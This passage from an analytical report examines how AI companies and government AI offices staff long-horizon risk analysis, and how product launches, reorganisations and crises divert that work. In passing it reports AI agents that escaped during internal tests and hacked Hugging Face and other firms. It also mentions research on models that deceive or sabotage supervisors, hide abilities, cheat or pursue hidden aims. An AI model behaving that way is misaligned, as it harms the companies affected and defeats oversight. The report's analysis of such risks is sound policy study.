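Altman had announced that team on 25 September 2024, the day his chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said she was leaving, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam was to report directly to Altman. After the team closed, an OpenAI spokesperson described it as a support unit that had explained the company's purpose to employees and the public, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*. The spokesperson said this work now belonged to the whole company and called the closure an ordinary reorganisation.

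Some reporters thought the team OpenAI had closed, Mission Alignment, had a much bigger role than it did. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) calls it the successor to Superalignment. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) wrote that Achiam had lost the power to review products before launch, a power that other accounts of the team do not mention. The team's name probably caused some of the confusion, because "alignment" normally refers to research on making AI systems do what people intend.

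OpenAI also contributed to the confusion. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes an earlier company description of the team's job as keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". A company closing a team has an obvious reason to understate the team's role. Data Phoenix suggests a middle position, that the team mostly handled communication but also checked that the company's internal operations were consistent with its mission. A group of six or seven with those duties was not a research laboratory, and closing it ended little long-range research unless it was still working on the projects it had inherited from Brundage.

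Achiam's next post was closer to long-horizon analysis. OpenAI made him chief futurist in February 2026, and he planned to work with Jason Pruet, a physicist at the company, to study how AI would transform the world. It was unclear whether he would have a team. He later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he tried to think about AI's side effects on society, the economy and security, according to Techyes' *Achiam started at OpenAI as an intern in the summer of 2017*.

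On 8 July 2026 he announced that he would leave on 24 July. ScienceNet (2026), a Chinese news site, reports that he had held the post for less than six months and gave no reason except that he could now work for the same mission outside a leading AI laboratory. OpenAI had not named a successor. When only one person holds such a post, no colleague can carry on a half-finished study, so even a friendly departure can end the work as completely as a hostile closure.

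### Under the chief strategy officer

By then OpenAI had another long-range unit. In June, Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that Ball, who had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy, would lead a new team called Strategic Futures. He started on 6 July, two days before Achiam announced his departure. According to Ball's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Taps Trump's Former AI Adviser For New Strategy Role* (2026), the team's remit covers catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems), the labour market, and relations between AI companies, governments and society.

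These are long-horizon subjects, but the team is "charged with shaping frontier AI policy" on them, and its work includes legislative proposals. Legislatures set their own timetables, and a company that wants to influence a bill has to respond within days. Revolving Door Project's *Dean Ball* says the team also works on internal governance, which might include the question in the fictional company's 2029 study. Like the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, Strategic Futures helps make policy as well as thinking about it, so urgent requests will probably compete with its planning too.

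The team reports to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, which puts it outside the research organisation, so the people who want to release a model don't set the pay of the team's analysts. But the team has to rely on the research organisation for evidence about unreleased models, and Kwon's own wishes could influence its conclusions.

Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* summarises a Wired investigation in which four sources said that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left, partly over what they saw as censorship. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was drifting away from real research and acting as OpenAI's propaganda arm. Shortly after he left, Kwon sent a memo saying that the company should "build solutions" and not only publish research on "hard subjects".

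This allegation of slanting comes from people who had done the work, so it is more direct evidence than most of the intelligence agencies' record provides, though those people resigned in frustration. Kwon's memo can also be read innocently, since Willmoore Kendall and Robert Gates both wanted analysts to identify what their leaders could do about a problem. Asking for solutions becomes harmful when an executive wants them instead of the findings. An economist could be right that AI will eliminate a certain kind of job and have no solution to offer.

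Ball has some freedom to say unwelcome things. In a lecture at Harvard on 22 October, he argued against a belief that he thinks people in the AI industry share but rarely state, that AI is bound to take over from humans as the main force shaping society, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). OpenAI published a version of the lecture on its website in November, with a note that the views were his and not necessarily the company's. But criticising a whole industry does OpenAI fairly little harm, so a forecast that its own next model will be hard to control would be a better test of his independence.

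*The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) opens with urgent work taking up people's attention. AI systems had found critical vulnerabilities in the internet's infrastructure, and companies were hurrying to fix them. "This is the urgent matter this month; next month there will be another," Ball writes. He expects such emergencies to overlap and much of AI policy to be made during them. He understands the problem well, and he evidently kept enough time to write about the longer term during a bad month. But because he heads the unit, his lecture is little evidence of how the rest of his team spent October.

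### Preparedness and the next release

The Preparedness team, by contrast, assessed models that OpenAI was about to release. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, it tracked three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. If a model reached the "high" level in any of them, OpenAI had to put safeguards in place before releasing it. Executives who wanted to launch a model therefore needed the team's assessment by a certain date, whereas they never had such a deadline for a chief futurist's work.

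This may be why Preparedness survived changes that would have ended a long-range team. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, reports that OpenAI moved Mądry, who had set up the team, to another research role in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the job the following spring and became an intern on a healthcare team. Preparedness outlasted both changes of leader, whereas Superalignment closed the week its heads left.

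In the summer of 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research teams. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, prepared to leave in July after the change. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Stan notes that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader once before in the previous two years. By the definitions used for placement, the merger moved safety staff partway from a separate unit towards an embedded one.

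Whether OpenAI then disbanded Preparedness is disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its subjects. A spokesperson told Constantin that the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The two accounts agree on most of the facts but differ on whether several specialists with one boss amount to a team.

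The framework tracked those same three subjects, so every danger with a release rule had a leader. The 2025 framework also listed subjects that needed more research before anyone could set a threshold. They included models that deliberately do badly in tests, models that undermine the safeguards around them, and models that can copy themselves and survive without human help. These subjects are closer to long-horizon work and to what happened at Hugging Face. The spokesperson's reply to Constantin named no leader for them, though they may have one.

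Constantin thinks the important change is that no single team now has the whole picture. Jain may have it, if she has enough time between launches. The al-Qaeda study that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center split among four analysts is a discouraging precedent. The parts of a catastrophic AI risk can interact similarly. A model that is good at hacking is more dangerous if it can also hide its abilities from testers, but a cyber specialist may never be asked whether it can.

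### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic separates research on future alignment problems from the protection of its current products. Leike joined in May 2024, soon after leaving OpenAI, to lead alignment research under Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. His researchers test whether models might deceive or sabotage the people supervising them. A different group, Safeguards, handles misuse of the products. This separation should spare alignment researchers from handling a brief wave of fraud or spam, but a senior executive could still reassign them in a larger crisis.

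Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests how dangerous the company's models could be in areas such as hacking and biology. In 2025 it had about 15 people, led by Logan Graham. Unusually for a technical team, it was part of the policy organisation run by co-founder Jack Clark. In March 2026 Anthropic combined it with the teams that study AI's effects on society and the economy to form the Anthropic Institute, which Clark leads as head of public benefit. The institute also planned a group to forecast AI progress, which would be long-horizon analysis.

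At its launch, the institute was a separate unit with a powerful sponsor. A founder is harder to dismiss and less likely to leave than a hired executive, and the institute's analysts did not depend on a research manager for their pay. Putting the red team in the same unit lets forecasters learn about new abilities from colleagues who tested them that week. But the red team will be among the first people a company calls after a model escapes, because they know how models hack, and the company may then pull in the forecasters who work beside them.

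Some researchers have decided that no placement is good enough. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, was leaving the industry in September 2026 because he feared that companies were racing to build self-improving systems nobody could control. He thought this might happen by the end of 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A protected post to study risks in 2030 is not very attractive to someone with that forecast.

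Google DeepMind has had staff working on AGI safety for longer than either rival, under various team names since about 2016. In early 2024 it created a single safety and alignment organisation under Anca Dragan. This included an AGI safety team, where Rohin Shah was a leader, and a team working on the safety of Google's then-current Gemini models. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, was the AGI team's executive sponsor. In April 2025 DeepMind researchers published a 145-page plan for making AGI safe, written on the assumption that AGI could plausibly exist by 2030.

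With both teams under her, Dragan could decide, without asking another department, whether to lend AGI researchers to a difficult Gemini launch. Legg's support may matter more than this reporting structure, because he stayed at the company and kept his standing while Sutskever lost his. But DeepMind also had a rich parent company and, in its early years, little pressure to sell products. Any of these could explain why its work lasted.

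### Spread through the company, or lost?

When a company disbands a safety team, it usually says the work will continue elsewhere, while critics usually say it has ended. After OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, it said the former members were doing similar work in their new roles, but its spokesperson could not say which teams they had joined, according to dev.ua. Without that information, outsiders could not check whether the work had continued.

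Dispersal can be a good idea, and advocates of placing analysts beside decision makers would expect an alignment researcher to achieve more in the group that trains the models than in a separate team whose papers that group never reads. The company's later publications can help show whether this has happened. In June 2024, a month after Superalignment closed, OpenAI published research on finding interpretable features inside GPT-4, but the team had done most of that work before it closed. Papers published so soon show that the company did not discard finished work, but not whether the researchers achieved more after they were dispersed.

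Later projects are more informative, and they mostly support the first reading. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers showed that a weaker model could catch a stronger one cheating by reading the reasoning the stronger model wrote out as it worked. This was close to Superalignment's original question of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. OpenAI also worked with an outside group, Apollo Research, on detecting models that secretly pursue their own aims. OpenAI's alignment research evidently continued after the team closed, whatever happened to the promised computing power.

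It is harder to tell whether the work of AGI Readiness continued. Any research group can run experiments on supervising models, but no product team or laboratory is responsible for judging whether the whole company is ready for AGI. If OpenAI has produced another assessment of its own readiness since October 2024, written by people with time to do it properly, then the work was spread across the company rather than lost. Weaker evidence comes from "An Alien Mind", an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in September 2026. Parekh considers it the most candid statement from a leading AI company this year about what it is building. The essay shows that concern about long-range risk survives at the top and that analysts might have a willing reader there, but not that anyone below Pachocki has six free weeks to study a particular danger.

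The later careers of former members suggest that both readings are incomplete. Leike continued his research at Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a company to build safe superintelligence. Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that reached far more readers than most internal forecasts do. Brundage founded a non-profit to promote independent audits of AI companies. Much of the long-range work therefore continued outside OpenAI. The public may have gained, since outsiders can publish what they like, but OpenAI lost analysts who knew its plans and could have objected before it made decisions.

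Even if everyone stays, a company can lose long-range work by dividing it too finely. Suppose the seven members of a disbanded team move to seven different teams and each spend one day a fortnight on their old subject. Together they provide 0.7 of a full-time analyst, but none of them can complete a study that needs six uninterrupted weeks.

A company that closes a long-horizon risk team and claims to have spread its work across other teams could make that claim easy to check. On the day it closes the team, it could list the unfinished studies, with a person responsible and a due date for each. A year later, an internal auditor could check which studies had been finished and ask the former members how much of their time still went to questions more than two years away. If the company can't produce such a list, critics have some reason to assume the work was dropped.

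### Crises or products?

The dates mostly suggest that the Hugging Face break-in did not cause several changes at OpenAI that happened around the same time. Ball announced his new job in June, before the events that the outside investigators studied began on 7 July. Achiam announced his departure on 8 July, and Wired had reported the merger of safety and research by 10 July. Companies do not usually plan the merger of two large departments in three days, so this one was probably under way before the break-in began.

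Only the change to Preparedness clearly came after the incident, and the reported motive was commercial. According to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI described it as streamlining before an initial public offering. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, links it to a wider effort to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. CTech points out that the incident made the timing look especially bad, because the team's job had been to anticipate extreme scenarios and similar behaviour had since turned up in models from Anthropic and Meta. If the incident had driven the decision, OpenAI would probably have enlarged the team.

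OpenAI said it redirected staff to security, safety and alignment after the break-in, which is the closest thing to direct evidence of a surge. Some of them may have been working on long-range questions, but they could equally have come from product teams, in which case safety work gained people. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation when those models escaped. That would have slowed both the response and any longer studies. None of these reports shows an analyst leaving a long-range study to work on the incident, so this effect, which is well known in intelligence agencies, remains unproven at OpenAI.

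Axios also lists other senior people who left in the same short period as Heidecke and Achiam, including Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been at the company less than a year. These departures probably harmed long-range work more than a three-week surge would have, because people sent to a crisis normally come back.

The case that products took resources from long-range work is stronger. Leike publicly complained about computing power, other former staff supported him, and Altman did not contradict him. That evidence is from 2023–24 and concerns a single team, but it is specific and involves a numerical promise.

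The remedy depends on whether a company is sending its analysts to crises or denying them resources. Superalignment needed a guaranteed amount of computing power each month, and somebody outside the research organisation with the authority to ask why it hadn't arrived. Limiting how many analysts a company can send to a crisis would not have helped, since nobody was reassigning the team's researchers. OpenAI's managers could have compared the promised computing power with usage records at any time, and a board committee could have asked for the comparison every quarter.

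## What government AI offices have tried

Governments don't launch models, so their AI staff don't face the launch pressure that the Superalignment team complained of. Their pressure comes from companies that want models tested before a release date, ministers who want briefings, and, at the European Commission, the need to enforce the AI Act.

The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the EU AI Office all date from the winter of 2023–24. Their founders wanted them mainly to test, study or regulate current AI, so anyone there who studies the 2030s competes with colleagues whose work is due sooner. The table shows each office's status in late 2026, but the staff figures are older.

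| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department | European Commission's digital department |
| Legal footing | A ministerial decision | A Commerce Department decision | A Commission decision and the AI Act |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff in 2025 | Very few, under an acting director | About 140 planned in 2024 |
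| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Who hires and dismisses | The department | The Commerce Department | The Commission |
| Who tasks | Its directors, within ministers' priorities | The Commerce Department and, increasingly, the White House | The Commission, within the AI Act |
| What they see | Unreleased models that companies choose to share | Unreleased models that companies choose to share | Whatever the Commission can demand by law |
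| Who receives the work | Ministers, companies and the public | Officials, and fewer outsiders than before | The Commission's leaders |

### Britain's institute

The British institute's first stated mission, in November 2023, was to "minimise surprise" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI, which also describes the work of a long-horizon analyst. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. He told it not to work on bias or free speech and to concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. He also gave it a new team, shared with the Home Office, to study criminal misuse, including fraud and child abuse images. Those are current problems, so the change shifted part of the institute's work towards present risks.

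The institute kept its longer-range research, and its 2025 research agenda still covered alignment and the control of AI systems that might work against their supervisors. The people doing this research are the closest that any of the three offices has to long-horizon analysts, though most of them look for technical solutions and don't forecast dangers. Since July 2025 the institute has also run the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers. A minister can't move these outside researchers to a crisis because they have other employers, as did the contractors who worked for Andrew Marshall's Pentagon office.

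Some of the AI Security Institute's routine testing also helps with longer-term questions. The institute measured the hacking skills of leading open-weight models, which anyone can download. Two recent ones performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Once a dangerous ability appears in a model that a company controls, a government has roughly that long before anyone can run a model with the same ability. An analyst planning for 2029 needs that number, and she would struggle to get it without colleagues who test models.

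The institute is a directorate of its department and has no separate legal existence, so its directors can reassign its researchers, and ministers can change the directors' priorities by announcement, as Kyle did. In November 2024 Kyle had promised legislation to make it a more independent public body, but two years later it was still part of the department.

The institute's link to the prime minister is unusually close. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) calls both roles full-time and says she gave them up because of personal circumstances. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford.

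Willmoore Kendall would have liked the double role, because it gave someone who knew the test results direct access to the country's leader. But the role also brought other work. In his tribute to her, the AI minister credited her with building up the institute, securing an AI deal with Ukraine and setting up AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages data centres. All of these may have been good uses of her time, but only the first was the institute's work, and the institute had only one chief technology officer.

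Her departure doesn't seem to have closed the channel to the prime minister. On 29 November the institute's two directors wrote to him directly, and the next day both they and Downing Street published the letter (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). One of the directors, Henry de Zoete, had been Rishi Sunak's AI adviser in 2023. Unlike an informal conversation, a published letter leaves a dated record of what the prime minister received. The institute has now worked under at least three prime ministers from two parties, which suggests its support doesn't depend on one sponsor.

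The weak part of the institute's placement is its access to models, because companies let it test unreleased models voluntarily and could stop. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder. If the institute became a regulator, it could demand access, but until it had that power, companies might share less with an organisation they expected to regulate them. A long-range forecast that embarrassed a developer could also lead that company to share less, and the analyst who wrote it would know that her colleagues' next test depended on the same company.

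Funding is less of a problem for now. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) listed protection from AI threats among the aims of its October package. Having put public safety in a headline announcement, the chancellor will find it awkward to cut the institute's funding within a year or two, though ministers can still decide what kind of safety work to fund.

### The American centre moves towards the White House

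The Biden administration founded the American office as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. This focus shortened the office's horizon more than the new name did, because an evaluator can show that a current model helps with a cyberattack by running it, but can't show today how a model built in 2030 will behave.

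Its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), provides no evidence that anyone there has begun to study the more distant future. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, a classic long-horizon subject, but the new name came from a change of vocabulary across the whole government. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September that the president had signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence".

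Leadership changes probably did more damage. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the director who took the job in April lost it within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported the resignation on 21 July, the day OpenAI published its first notice about the Hugging Face break-in. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director while keeping that job, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

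A director who stays three months can't protect a two-year study, and an acting director who also runs an entire standards agency has little time to try. The budget also keeps the staff small. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 40 specialists and leaves nothing for computing power. There is no sign that any of them works mainly on the longer term.

In October, The Information reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They were to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the centre's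 leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions on AI. Donald Russell gave much the same reason in 1945 for transferring the State Department's researchers to its policy offices.

Most of what is known about the new arrangement comes from anonymous sources. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A second-hand account from Reuters describes an actual transfer. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions. The accounts differ on how formal the change is, but in both, the White House gains influence over the centre's assignments while the Commerce Department continues to pay its staff.

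Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Supporters thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Neither side could yet point to an example. It is more worrying that the centre had already stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. Members of Congress were asking why in August, two months before the reported transfer. Publishing the reports lets outsiders notice slanted findings. If the centre's work goes only to officials who also want American companies to win, outsiders may never learn that a finding was softened.

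In June the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would give the centre a firmer legal basis and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Both chambers must still pass the bill before this Congress ends in January 2027, or it will have to start again. The experience of the Pentagon's testing office suggests that the bill should also require the centre to publish its evaluations, so that Congress can check its work.

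### Brussels begins to enforce

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position of the three. The Commission created it by a decision in January 2024. The AI Act, which the European Parliament and member states passed that year, gives the Commission sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and assigns the work to the office. A future commissioner could rename the office, but the Commission would still have to carry out its duties.

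The founding decision lists monitoring for unforeseen risks from general-purpose models among the office's tasks. Eighteen months later, the chairs who had drafted the safety part of the Code of Practice wrote that nobody at the office had the job of monitoring frontier AI. Both can be accurate, because the monitoring task had no deadline and the office spent those months writing guidelines and helping to finish the code, which had deadlines.

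The EU AI Office's powers to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its break-in. By mid-October the office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Euronews story cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies to its questions. Formal investigations over agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms could open before the end of the month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

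Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during internal tests. The dispute affects more than fines, since many long-horizon risks arise inside a company, for instance when AI systems take over its research. If the exemption covers such activity, the office may lack the power to investigate the risks its analysts would most want to study.

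The investigations would occupy staff for much longer than a crisis does. The same department of the Commission opened an investigation of the social network X in December 2023, under a different law, and issued its first fine two years later. If each AI investigation took six technical specialists two years, two investigations would use 24 person-years, compared with the 24 person-weeks the fictional company used when it sent all eight of its analysts to a three-week crisis.

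The number of staff in the office who could do such work is uncertain. The planned total of 140 included lawyers, policy staff and people who promote AI in Europe, and the Commission competes for engineers with companies that pay far more. The office also can't easily scale back an investigation once it has begun, because the companies' lawyers will exploit any gap in the evidence. If the office is short of specialists in 2027, it will probably move them to investigations from work that doesn't lead to court.

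Enforcement does give the office information that the British and American offices can only request. The office can require documents and, in some circumstances, access to a model. It is also the natural place to compare developers' forecasts, made under the Code of Practice, of when their models will reach the next risk tier. An analyst with a few months could check which companies had been too optimistic in the previous round, and by how much. This would be long-horizon work using material that no outside researcher has in full.

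The AI Act also provides for a panel of up to 60 independent experts, which can send the office a formal alert about a general-purpose model. But an alert must generally concern a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or a model powerful enough to fall under the strictest rules. An expert who thinks that companies will lose track of their own research by 2029 has no particular model to report. The panel's members also have other jobs, so they are better placed to check a long study than to write one.

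### Release dates, ministers and investigations

Testing models before release is mostly steady work that an office can plan and hire for. If six companies each bring an office four models a year, and each test takes two weeks, a team that tests one model at a time is busy for 48 weeks of the year. It would be a mistake to expect the same people to write long-range studies too, because they have hardly any time between tests. Holmström and Milgrom's advice to put easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure ones in separate jobs fits this case well.

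Ministers' requests are harder to plan for because they depend on the news, which nobody can predict. They also go to the most senior staff, whom ministers know by name. The British institute and the American centre are both exposed to this problem, the American one more so if three of its few leaders work at the White House. A senior official who spends the day on the president's questions can't protect a junior colleague's study from other people's requests.

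The EU office is further from any single politician, so urgent political questions disrupt it less, though a commissioner's office can also send them. Its main risk is that legal work will gradually draw analysts away from long studies. People return to their old jobs after a crisis, but after two years on a case, an analyst's study is out of date, and she may have become such a good investigator that nobody wants to release her.

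Of the three, Britain's institute has the best arrangement for long-horizon work in late 2026. It has money, test data, someone in Downing Street who reads its work, and grant holders whom nobody can reassign. But no rule would protect those advantages under a less interested government. The EU office has such a rule but probably too few people. The American centre currently lacks both the rule and enough people, and its closeness to the White House gives it, at best, influence over short-term decisions.

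### A Pentagon committee for the far future

In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must forecast how AI may develop over several time horizons, including towards AGI, assess how far rival countries have got, and propose how the armed forces should adopt and control systems more advanced than any that now exist. Its remit fits the definition of long-horizon risk analysis more closely than the remit of any of the three offices does.

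The committee's members are about as senior as the Pentagon can offer. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and the other members include under secretaries, the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the head of the department's AI office. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and nobody can fairly judge it by its output before then. It closes at the end of 2027.

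Its use of time is easier to estimate. Suppose it has 15 members who meet for two hours every quarter. Between April 2026 and the end of January 2027, they would meet at most four times, for a combined 120 hours, or three weeks of one person's full-time work. One part of the fictional 2029 study needs six uninterrupted weeks. The members could not write a serious forecast in those meetings even if they discussed nothing else, so the quality of the report depends on the staff who draft it.

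Such staff are scarce. Nine months before the act became law, Hegseth closed the Office of Net Assessment, which dispersed the dozen people best prepared to help. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that Government Accountability Office auditors found a shortage in a separate part of the Pentagon's AI work. The office responsible since 2022 for overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. The department's main AI office has meanwhile become the Super Intelligence Office, and experts quoted in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) want it to be as open with the public as it used to be.

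A committee of deputies has a great advantage because its members can act on a warning themselves by changing budgets and doctrine. It might work rather well if full-time analysts drafted the report and the members spent their 120 hours challenging it. The committee's closing date is harder to deal with. It will close at least two years before any forecast for 2030 can be checked, and nobody will have the job of checking unless Congress extends the committee or names a successor.

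President Trump's Super Intelligence Force has similarly busy members and an even wider brief. Its leader, Jay Clayton, is also director of national intelligence, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force is to reach out to consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. This outreach amounts to a programme of meetings. The White House has separately asked the president's science and technology council for a report on AI's risks, which could be the administration's most useful long-range document if the council gets enough staff and time.

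### Britain's central AI risk staff

Britain has tried a more modest approach that relies on ordinary officials. In February 2024 the government said it had recruited a central team in the science and technology department to monitor AI risks across the economy. The team, later known as the Central AI Risk Function, had the job of keeping a risk register, finding gaps between regulators and prompting other departments to prepare. It was separate from the AI Security Institute, which belonged to the same department.

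It is unclear whether the function still exists in late 2026, at least under that name. There have been two changes of prime minister and several reorganisations of AI policy since it was created, and a team like this can be merged into another without an announcement. If this has happened, few people outside the department would have noticed, which is a common risk for units that mainly produce an internal register.

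A risk register also covers a shorter period than it seems to. Officials normally score each risk by how likely it is over the next few years and how bad it would be, then name someone to manage it. This works for floods and power cuts because officials have records of them. A danger that depends on AI models nobody has built yet gets a low or arbitrary score, and no department wants responsibility for it.

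The Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, used a better method for such dangers in 2023. It published five scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from one in which advanced systems behave unpredictably to one in which AI falls short of everyone's expectations. Its staff had no models to test or companies to regulate, so they were able to finish the work. But scenarios quickly become outdated when the technology changes this fast. The AI Security Institute now has three years of measurements that could show which of the five the world is following, and an analyst could make the comparison in a few weeks a year if either organisation assigned the work.
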